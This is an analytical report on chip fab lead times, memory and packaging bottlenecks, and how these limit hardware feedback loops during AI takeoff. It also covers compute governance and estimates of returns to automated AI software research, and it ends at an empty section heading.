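# Chip factory lead times: how they limit AI's hardware feedback and what time they give compute governance

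## What lies between an order for chips and a working data center

AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones. A factory that makes chips on silicon wafers is called a fab. A new fab for the most advanced chips costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build and equip. Its lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and getting useful output from it. AI software develops in much shorter cycles, of months or less.

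The difference matters if AI becomes useful enough that far more computing capacity (compute) is suddenly worth buying. How soon that compute could be available shapes takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If new chips could arrive within months, gains in AI could quickly lead to more hardware, which could lead to further gains. If they take years, the early part of a takeoff has to run on the chips already in place and those that existing fabs keep producing, and its speed depends largely on how much software alone can improve AI.

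Fab lead times also matter for compute governance, in which governments steer AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute. This is feasible mainly because chips are physical goods from very few suppliers. If a country lost access to those suppliers, for instance through export controls, fab lead times would help determine how long it needed to replace them.

### The path of one chip

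AI processors are usually designed by companies that own no fabs, such as Nvidia, and manufactured by a foundry such as TSMC. Designers have to begin early on leading-edge chips, which use the newest manufacturing processes, such as TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that customers need two to three years to make full use of an advanced process and prepare a product for it, then one to two more to ramp that product up. A buyer who wants more of a chip already in production skips this stage, so a sudden rise in demand would go first to existing designs.

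The fab then builds many copies of the chip, layer by layer, on a thin disk of silicon called a wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print patterns and requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 article by Falan Yinug for the US Semiconductor Industry Association, reports that the whole sequence can take up to 1,400 steps and that finishing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

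Those figures are probably too low now. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), from SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, found that the average time a wafer spends in a fab had grown by 14.8% a year since 2020. At that rate, 14 to 20 weeks would become roughly 24 to 35 after four years. SEMI's rate covers the whole industry, so it gives reason to doubt the older figures but doesn't measure any TSMC line. TSMC's Wei did tell investors, in remarks quoted by SemiAnalysis, that mass production of 3 nm chips would begin in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers take so long to process.

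It is less clear how much of this is unavoidable. Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra fast cycle time at 2nm* reported that the Japanese newcomer Rapidus promises a 15-day cycle for urgent batches of 2 nm wafers. If the company manages it, much of the usual wait is presumably time spent queuing between machines. But Rapidus plans to start mass production only in 2027, and rushing a few batches past the others is different from speeding up a full fab.

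Some of the chips on a finished wafer don't work. The share that work is called the yield, which tends to start low on a new process and rise as engineers find the causes of defects. Two fabs that process the same number of wafers can therefore deliver quite different numbers of usable chips.

Meanwhile other companies, including SK hynix, make the memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor, close enough to supply it with data at high speed. Hsu (2025) describes the extra steps. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper, adds metal wiring and tiny solder bumps, bonds the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds it thin from the back and puts bumps on that side too. Then it removes the carrier, stacks the chips and molds them into a block. One of the two common stacking methods presses each layer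 into place with heat, which lengthens the cycle. TrendForce, a market research firm, put the time from starting an HBM wafer to the final product at more than two quarters, so the memory can easily take longer to make than the processor. HBM also uses up production capacity, because it needs over three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, by SEMI's calculation.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory, and TSMC's main method is called CoWoS. Yinug allowed six weeks for assembly, testing and packaging of chips in general, but CoWoS is more demanding. In recent years, waiting for packaging capacity has caused the larger delay. SEMI described half-finished wafers piling up in 2025 because packaging could not keep pace, and on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) Wei conceded that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited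 customers' growth. Making more wafers would not have helped those customers much without more packaging capacity.

The wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks and the remaining steps take six, for a total of 20 to 26 weeks. Yinug's own total from order to delivery is up to 26 weeks. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that purchases of tens of thousands of AI chips took very roughly half a year. Meta, for example, waited six months for an expansion of 10,000 chips. These times assume that the chip is already designed and that the production lines have free space. When the lines are full, a buyer waits for another customer's slot or for new capacity.

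The chips still need a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years to build, though xAI finished its Colossus site, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. The largest sites take longer. Meta expects its Hyperion cluster, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the start. Construction can continue while the fab processes the wafers, so the two waits overlap, and the compute can go live only when the longer one ends. In January 2026, the wait for chips was the longer one. Cloud companies had told Wei that they began working on their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck.

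### Four delays that go by the same name

"Lead time" for chips can mean several things, and the figures differ by a factor of ten. Four of these meanings matter here.

| Delay | Count starts | Count stops | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a wafer | A blank wafer enters the line | The finished wafer leaves it | 14–20 weeks for advanced processes in 2021 (Yinug), probably more now |
| Delivering equipment | A chipmaker orders the machines | The machines arrive | 12–18 months (Epoch AI) |
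| Building a fab | The company starts to spend on it | Volume production begins | 2–3 years (TSMC) |
| Ramping a fab | Volume production begins | The fab reaches full output | 1–2 years (TSMC) |

The third row needs some interpretation, since Wei never defined "build". The table takes it to mean the time from the first spending to volume production, as his and his finance chief Wendell Huang's comments in January 2026 suggest. They said that money TSMC spent in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027, with the real increase in 2028 and 2029. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026), a commentary on the company, lists the jobs involved: secure land, put up the shell, install utilities, fit out the clean rooms, and get very complicated equipment working.

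At TSMC's second fab in Arizona, much of the lead time comes after construction. The building was complete by mid-January 2026, and machines were due to be installed that year. In October, TSMC was still moving machines in and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. That puts at least 17 months between the finished building and the first volume production. A government or rival watching the site by satellite would have seen a complete fab well before it made anything for customers.

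Older figures for construction are lower. *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), a paper from the Semiconductor Industry Association, gave an average of 18 to 24 months for a new fab. That average covered fabs of every kind, many simpler than TSMC's newest, and the paper did not specify whether it included installing the machines. Public announcements can also make lead times look shorter than they are. In October 2026, TSMC disclosed that it would build another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. But TSMC already has fabs there and has run the 3 nm process since 2022, and preparation may well have begun before the announcement.

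The delays in the table partly overlap. A company can order machines while the fab's shell is being built, so the 12 to 18 months of delivery can fall within the two or three years of construction. Delivery time matters most where clean-room space is already available. Epoch AI estimates that fitting more machines into an existing fab takes about two years, including installation and the time needed to reach high yield.

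Ramping follows building, but a fab sells chips throughout its ramp, as engineers add machines, raise yield and bring in more customers' products. The time to full output therefore includes both building and ramping, while the first useful chips come a year or two sooner. "Ramping" can also refer to a single chip. Yinug's article allows about 24 weeks to perfect the process for one chip and raise its yield and volume, which is a much smaller job than filling a new fab.

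A longer lead time underlies all four and starts in the research laboratory. On the July 2026 call, TSMC said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and ramp that capacity. The example was A14, the successor to 2 nm, due in volume production in 2028. The figure applies to new technology, so a company that wants more chips of a kind it already makes can skip the development time.

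### How the wait grows with the size of the order

Which delay a buyer faces depends on how much it wants to buy, and Epoch AI based its 2025 estimates on this. The dollar figures below are one AI company's investment in compute, not the price of a fab.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
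| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From this, Epoch AI drew the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The ends of the table roughly fit the rule, since four tenfold steps lead from $30 million and no wait to $300 billion and a wait of four to five years. The steps in between are uneven. Upgrading a fab takes no longer than building the very large data center in the row above it, and the biggest jump comes at the end, when upgrades no longer suffice and a new fab is needed. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the rule is rough. Elsewhere in the same article, it says the lead time might grow by four months per tenfold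 increase "instead of 8 months", which is inconsistent with the rule's figure of a year.

Epoch AI used the rule to argue that compute growth will slow. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion in 2025, had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. Continued growth at that pace would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. The forecast also assumes that investors scale up in steps and wait for the returns on one before they pay for the next. If AI suddenly made compute far more valuable, this assumption would be more likely to fail than the one about physical delays. TSMC's customers already discuss their needs with it at least two to three years ahead, and in 2026 it was expanding based on their forecasts. Eager investors can start projects sooner and run several at once, but they have much less power over how long a fab takes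 once work has begun.

The $300 billion threshold also applies to a single buyer. Several large buyers that share the same fabs reach the limit together while each is still well below it, which is why TSMC was adding new fabs in 2026.

TSMC, which builds most of these fabs, provides the best check on Epoch AI's figure in the last row. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in April, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". That makes three to five years to full output, compared with Epoch AI's four to five.

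The two ranges agree less closely than they seem to, because they start and end at different points. Epoch AI's count starts when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for the fab, and it includes time for permits and other work before construction. It ends somewhere between the first chips and full capacity, a definition Epoch AI admits is vague. Environmental reviews under US federal law alone averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to delay fabs less in the current political climate. Wei's count probably leaves out most of this early work and continues until full output. Two to three years is the better estimate for first chips from a fab that already has its land and permits. A newcomer without a site, trained staff or a working process should expect to take longer than either range.

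Wei had a motive to stress the difficulty, because the question was about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips outside TSMC. Culpium wondered whether his answer was partly meant to give Musk doubts. But Wei had given the same estimate of two to three years in January, when an analyst asked when TSMC's own shortage would end and a shorter estimate would have pleased customers. The Arizona schedule is also consistent with that estimate.

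### Three feedback loops and their time lags

These delays come up in the debate on takeoff because of the idea that AI could speed up its own improvement. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways this could happen. In the software loop, AI improves AI software, such as training methods and data, which produces better AI without new chips. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing methods, so the same number of fabs produces more compute. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and equipment, which produce more chips.

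Each feedback loop has a lag between the work and its effect on AI. For software, the main lag is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months. Adjusting an existing model takes much less time. Better chip technology has to be introduced in the fabs, which then need to make a useful stock of the new chips, and Forethought allows many months for this. Increasing chip production requires building new fabs, which takes years.

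Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the same order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies have all the data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is more varied, needs physical experiments, and depends on knowledge that specialists outside the AI companies pass on through apprenticeship. Running the whole of chip production would take advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

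If the software loop were strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, it would cause a software intelligence explosion, and most of that explosion could be over before a fab started on its first day shipped any wafers. Whether the loop is strong enough depends on how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns. If it isn't, faster progress has to wait for one of the hardware loops.

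Forethought's "many months" for chip technology covers a different period from the five to seven years that TSMC quotes for a new process. Forethought counts from when the better technology exists until there are enough new chips to matter. TSMC counts from the start of the research, which people still mostly do, and includes building the capacity. AI that did the research far faster would shorten the first part of TSMC's count, and a better design for an existing process would need no new fab. The chip production loop can't avoid construction, so its lag would shrink only if AI found quicker ways to build and equip fabs, which Forethought thinks possible once the other loops are running.

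## How much AI compute can grow before new fabs open

A fab started today makes no chips for two to three years, but the world's compute stock keeps growing in the meantime because existing fabs keep making AI chips and most older chips stay in use. Epoch AI's data collection *AI scaling* shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if the past year's sales count as 1, the year before contributed 0.4, the year before that 0.16, and so on, for a total stock of about 1.67. If sales then stayed at 1 a year for three years, the stock would reach 4.67, or 2.8 times its starting size.

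Keeping old chips longer adds little to the stock while sales grow this fast. If owners retired chips after six years instead of four, the stock would be about 2% larger, because so few chips are that old. With flat sales, the same change would eventually add 50%. Old chips also need more power per operation, so an owner short of electricity may prefer to replace them. Longer use therefore matters mainly when the supply of new chips stalls or a buyer loses access to it.

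Growth beyond the flat-sales case has to come from fabs that companies started building earlier, from more AI wafers out of existing fabs, or from more compute per wafer. The shortage of 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how much each can add.

### How TSMC responded to the shortage

In November 2025, Wei estimated that TSMC's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of what its major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). He seems to have meant that customers wanted roughly three times what TSMC could make, but he was speaking at an awards ceremony and didn't define the figure. It probably overstates real demand, because rivals that all expect to win the same market will together ask for too many chips. Wei told investors the following July that each customer gives an honest forecast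 but "all the truth together is not a truth".

TSMC still expanded its investment plans in response to the demand. It had spent $101 billion on new capacity and other investment over the previous three years. For 2026 alone, it first budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion, then raised this in July to $60 billion to $64 billion, with 70% to 80% of the money for advanced processes. By October, according to 张's transcript, nearly 20 fabs were under construction, with 13 in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and five or six abroad. The accompanying article also mentions nearly 25 projects, which may include more than fabs.

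Demand for equipment rose just as sharply. 도 (2026), in *AI칩 수요폭발 이정도였나…TSMC “공장 20개 짓는데도 턱없이 부족*, reported an estimate by TSMC senior vice president Hou Yung-ching that it was 1.9 times as high in July 2026 as at the end of 2025. Hou put building work at four to five times past levels and said that a serious shortage of construction workers, in both Taiwan and the US, made it hard to add capacity quickly. Two months earlier, TSMC had told investors it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion.

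Almost none of this spending could raise output in 2026. But TSMC's revenue that year grew much faster than the company had expected. In April it forecast growth of over 30% in dollar terms, in July slightly over 40%, and in October about 44%. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more chips, but it suggests that existing fabs and those already ramping up could produce more than TSMC thought at the start of the year.

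### Fabs that were already on the way

The fabs that open in the next two or three years are the result of earlier decisions. If demand jumped tomorrow, compute would still grow at a pace set partly by what chipmakers expected a few years ago. TSMC's schedule in late 2026 looked like this:

| Fab | Stage in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, 2 nm | Ramping | Since late 2025 |
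| Tainan, 3 nm | Under construction | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab, 3 nm | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further 3 nm fab | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab, 3 nm | In progress | 2028 |
| Arizona, third fab, 2 nm and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fifth fab | Ground broken in December 2026 | No public date |

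The 2 nm fabs make the most difference at first. TSMC expects their annual capacity to more than double in 2027. They accounted for 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm, citing demand for AI.

The further Tainan fab seems to contradict Wei's rule that a fab takes two to three years to build, since its announcement came only 15 to 20 months before volume production. The gap is even shorter for the first Tainan fab in the table, which TSMC presented as part of its new 3 nm plan in April 2026, at most 14 months before production was due. Construction of that fab must have been well advanced by then.

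There are signs that TSMC had also prepared the later fab. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that the company had already completed 20 wafer fabs and packaging and testing facilities in the city, so it had local workers and suppliers and an established process. In July, TSMC's plans for Taiwan included 13 fabs, and it gave the same number in October when it announced the extra one. The new fab may already have been among the 13, perhaps for another process, or TSMC may not have updated the count.

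TSMC had probably ordered the fab's EUV machines before October or could take them from another project. A fab that starts volume production in early 2028 needs its machines during 2027, and ASML had sold nearly all its planned 2027 output of standard EUV machines by July 2026. TSMC hasn't disclosed what it had built or ordered for this fab, so it is uncertain how much of the usual two to three years had already passed. Wei estimates that going from the start of volume production to full output takes one to two years, so full output would come in 2029 or the first half of 2030.

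Building in Arizona is slower, even for the same 3 nm process. The second fab there will take at least 17 months to go from finished building to volume production, about as long as Tainan takes from announcement to volume production. Once the building is finished, TSMC has to install the machines and get the line to produce usable chips consistently, and customers have to check their own designs on it, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Wei told shareholders in June that meeting US customers' needs from American fabs would take a very long time. Thubron's *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"* lists labor shortages and delayed environmental permits among the reasons.

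A fast schedule in Tainan is therefore weak evidence about how quickly anyone could build a fab elsewhere, but it shows how much time an established chipmaker can save by having sites, workers and machine orders ready before it knows exactly what it will make.

### More AI wafers from existing fabs

Phone and PC chips use many of the same manufacturing processes as AI chips, so TSMC could in principle shift wafer capacity from them to AI chips. TSMC's high-performance computing category, which includes AI processors but also other processors and networking chips, rose from 61% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third. The share from phones fell from 26% to 21%.

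This apparent shift from phones to AI came from TSMC's overall growth rather than a fall in phone revenue. The company's total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same two quarters. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, gained about $10 billion, while phone revenue rose slightly, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. These figures would not show a shift from PC processors to AI processors, because both count as high-performance computing.

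TSMC therefore still has most of its phone-chip capacity in reserve for AI. If it moved all of its phone-chip capacity to high-performance computing, and revenue per wafer were equal, the high-performance computing category would grow by about 31%. AI could grow by a larger percentage because it makes up only part of that category and could also displace other processors within it.

Several things limit how much wafer capacity can move from phones to AI chips. Many phone wafers come from older processes that are of little use for AI processors. TSMC said in April that it does not "play favorites" among its customers, and it has reasons to keep phone makers as customers because they will still buy chips if AI demand falls. Expensive memory has weakened sales of cheaper phones and PCs, but high-end phones, which use the newest chips, were still selling well. If AI buyers were willing to pay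 far more, I'd expect TSMC to become less neutral, though mostly with wafers it had not yet promised to anyone. The transfer would take roughly half a year for chips with a finished design.

TSMC is also converting older lines. It uses some of its 5 nm machines in Taiwan to support 3 nm production, and shifts work among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines. This avoids constructing a building and much of the wait for new machines. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, 3 nm rose from 25% to 33% of wafer revenue, while 5 nm fell from 36% to 28%. Because total revenue also grew, 3 nm sales rose by about 70% and 5 nm sales barely changed.

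All of this happened before the first of the new 3 nm fabs opened. It's hard to say how much was due to conversion, since TSMC has not disclosed how many machines it converted, and productivity, prices and delivery timing also affect revenue. Conversion also takes away older capacity that AI needs. Chipmakers are still investing in 5 nm and 4 nm capacity because AI data centers need many chips besides the newest processors.

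Chipmakers can also add smaller amounts of capacity by upgrading machines and reusing old buildings. ASML sells upgrades that let machines already in a fab process more wafers. Its combined revenue from service and upgrades was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from just under €2 billion a year earlier. TSMC is closing two of its oldest fabs, which use smaller wafers, to free space for leading-edge work. Reusing that space saves some construction, but TSMC still needs machines to put in it.

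### More compute from each wafer

Yield matters more for AI processors than for phone chips because they are so large. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and the share of working chips is

Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of defects per unit of area. Take a processor of 8 cm² and 0.1 defects per cm². Yield is then 45%. If engineers cut defects by 30%, it rises to 57%, which gives 27% more chips from the same wafers. For a phone chip of 1 cm², the same improvement raises yield from 90% to 93%, a gain of only 3%.

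Designers build spare circuits into AI chips and sell processors with a few faulty sections switched off, so the actual gain is smaller than the formula gives. TSMC doesn't publish yields for its 3 nm or 2 nm products. After four years of production, 3 nm yields probably have little room left to improve, but yields on the newer 2 nm process may have more.

Better chip designs can add more compute. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of TPUs, the processors Broadcom supplies to Google, rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total compute doubled. Compute per chip therefore rose by about 21%, as newer models replaced older ones. Such jumps come with new models, so they don't happen every quarter. A more powerful chip may also use more silicon, in which case compute per wafer grows less than compute per chip.

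Counting raw operations can understate the benefit of newer chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

Better chip designs also take a long time to develop. Most of the chips that will go on sale in the next two to three years are already in development. If demand rises suddenly, companies can switch production to their best existing design within months. Designs much better than those already in development will take longer, unless AI speeds up the design work.

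Improvements in the manufacturing process make a modest contribution. TSMC expects its A14 process to fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area than 2 nm, and to run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. Together, these gains amount to at most about 38%. The new process arrives roughly three years after its predecessor and needs its own fab capacity.

### Memory, packaging and lithography machines

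More processor wafers are useful only if the supply of other parts grows too. Phone chips don't need HBM, and most don't need the kind of packaging that AI processors do, so each wafer that TSMC moves from phones to AI creates new demand for both.

Memory was in short supply throughout 2026, which pushed up the prices of HBM and ordinary memory. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% gross margin. Such profits gave memory makers a strong reason to expand. ASML expected its machine sales to them to grow by over 75% in 2026, compared with over 25% for makers of advanced processors. It described plans for several "megafabs", whose capacity would come online in phases over the coming years.

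In the short run, memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but each bit of HBM displaces more than three bits of ordinary memory, which drives up the price of everything else that uses memory. The switch also doesn't entirely relieve TSMC, because some HBM stacks sit on a base chip that TSMC makes with its 3 nm process. Sales of chipmaking machines indicate that large additions to capacity are on the way, with the same kind of delay as at TSMC, though these sales don't show how much HBM reaches customers.

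Packaging capacity was so short that Wei welcomed competition from EMIB-T, Intel's packaging technology. Customers who package their chips elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC, and selling wafers is TSMC's main business. TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing and the masks that carry chip patterns.

ASML has expanded faster than one might expect for a maker of such complicated machines. It sold 66 new lithography machines of all types in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025) and 113 in the same quarter a year later. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would mean roughly 85 and then 110 machines.

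ASML can ship 30% more machines in 2027 without new clean rooms, by using its existing buildings better. Finance chief Roger Dassen said on the July call that the 2027 machines would also be faster on average, so together they would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines did (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The 45% is growth in the capacity ASML adds each year. The world's total EUV capacity grows more slowly, and memory makers take a large share of the machines.

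In October, Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that planned supply would still fall short of demand in both years, and that some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML does not quote a delivery time in months, but 2027 was nearly sold out by July, so a chipmaker that ordered an EUV machine in October 2026 without a reserved place would probably wait until 2028, or at least 15 months. Epoch AI's figure of 12 to 18 months for equipment in general now looks optimistic for these machines.

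### Did lead times slow the growth of compute?

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute as projects got larger. Its 2026 data show no such slowdown yet. The computing power of AI chips sold was still doubling about every nine months (2.5-fold a year). The record for the largest single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year). The forecast started from OpenAI's growth of 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI was increasing its spending on compute threefold a year.

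This counts against an early slowdown, but the forecast was mostly about later years, when a single company's investment would be large enough to require new fabs. No company had reached that scale in 2026. Epoch AI also based the forecast on a different measure, the dollar value of compute. Its data on chips and data centers measure computing power, which grows faster than dollar value because the price of computing power falls.

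The largest data centers can also grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while by taking a bigger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of that total in 2025, so they could expand three- to fivefold with no new chips if they took over everyone else's. They won't get all of them, but this kind of growth needs no new fabs and can make a slowdown in chip production hard to see for several years.

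The lag was easier to see in the gap between supply and demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a "compute crunch" was coming, after estimating that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to process them. TSMC reported a growing shortage of chips over the same period. Buyers were willing to pay for faster growth, but supply stayed on roughly the same 2.5-fold trend.

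Lead times had not made compute grow more slowly than before, but they seem to have stopped it from growing much faster when demand rose, which may matter more for takeoff. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a trend fitted to all the data since 2024 could hide some acceleration in the latest quarters. Growth was faster in 2023, when AI used a smaller share of the industry's capacity. It may have been easier to take wafers from other products then, although Epoch AI's summary doesn't give a cause.

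### An example with no new fabs for three years

Suppose that leading-edge wafer capacity stays fixed for three years. This is harsher than reality, given the fabs under construction, but it isolates what the other sources can do. Annual output of AI compute then grows by the product of three factors:

growth in output = reallocation × chip design × yield.

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to cover a plausible range. AI chips start out using half of all leading-edge wafers, which seems reasonable if high-performance computing brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue and AI is most but not all of it. The design factor is the yearly gain in compute per wafer, and it compounds. The stock starts at 1.67 times the past year's sales, as above, and no chips are retired.

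| | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of wafers after three years | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Factor from reallocation | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Yearly gain from design | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Factor from design over three years | 1.52 | 2.20 | 3.38 |
| Factor from yield | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Annual output after three years | 1.9× | 3.6× | 7.3× |
| Average growth per year | 1.24× | 1.54× | 1.94× |
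| Compute stock after three years | 3.8× | 5.5× | 8.8× |

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, annual output and the stock would both grow 15.6-fold in the same period. Fixed fab capacity would therefore greatly slow compute growth, even in the optimistic case. But AI companies would still end up with over five times the compute they started with in the middle case, and nearly four times in the cautious case.

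The result depends most on design, which is also the least certain factor. Lowering only the yearly design gain in the middle case from 30% to 15% reduces the growth in output from 3.6-fold to 2.5-fold. Raising yield from the cautious to the optimistic value changes the result by only 14%. The table also assumes that HBM and packaging keep pace. In the middle case, they would have to support about 65% more working processors of the same size, and memory supply would probably have to grow by more than 65%, since faster processors need more data. Suppliers could not have managed this in 2026.

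Fabs already in the pipeline would raise these figures. If they added 25% to leading-edge wafer capacity each year, growth in the middle case would rise from 1.54-fold to 1.92-fold a year, still below the recent trend.

The gains from reallocating wafers and improving yield are also limited. Once 90% of wafers go to AI chips, switching the rest adds only another 11%, and yield can't exceed 100%. If AI companies exhausted these gains in the first year of a takeoff, growth after that would depend on better designs and on fabs already planned before the takeoff began.

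## Whether software research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Without new fabs, AI companies would have less than nine times their current compute after three years, even in the optimistic case above. Much faster AI progress would have to come mainly from the software loop, which has the shortest lag and will probably be automated first.

The chips already installed could also run a very large research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. It divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's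 systems, and it leaves no capacity for paying customers. But frontier AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even the low end would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

Whether this workforce could make progress accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much research it can do without more chips for experiments.

### When better software pays for the next improvement

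The usual measure of diminishing returns is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research input to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of compute can do.

Suppose that AI does all the research and r is 1.2. By the time the total amount of research has doubled, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so the same chips do 2.3 times as much research per month. The next doubling requires twice as much research but takes only 87% as long, and later doublings keep getting shorter. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Full automation could still make research much faster when r is below 1, because it adds so many researchers at once, but the jump in speed would not sustain itself.

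Chan and colleagues calculated that with an r of about 1.4, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The same series would fit infinitely many doublings into about 19 months, which is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point as software approaches physical limits. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before then, but with very wide uncertainty.

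Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and it gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself. The estimate of r comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which also gives about a 60% chance that more than three years' AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' progress would. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year, so three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million.

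Other estimates of r are similarly uncertain. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) estimates r separately for several areas of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these figures and an older estimate from computer chess by Erdil and colleagues, and adds a new one.

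| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

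All but one of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates also share some weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighboring fields. Most estimates use the efficiency of training, although the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the efficiency of running models. All of them come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may be due to more chips. In that case, r would be lower if the number of chips stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

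Tadepalli focused on the compute needed to run models at a fixed level of performance. Each year it fell by a factor of about 2.5 while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an r barely above 1.

Tadepalli added a second condition because a huge number of mediocre researchers might never match one excellent one. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. Recent progress on long tasks suggests that this condition is easier to meet than the efficiency condition. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he cautions that this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and including it would probably lower the figure.

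### How a fixed number of chips limits research

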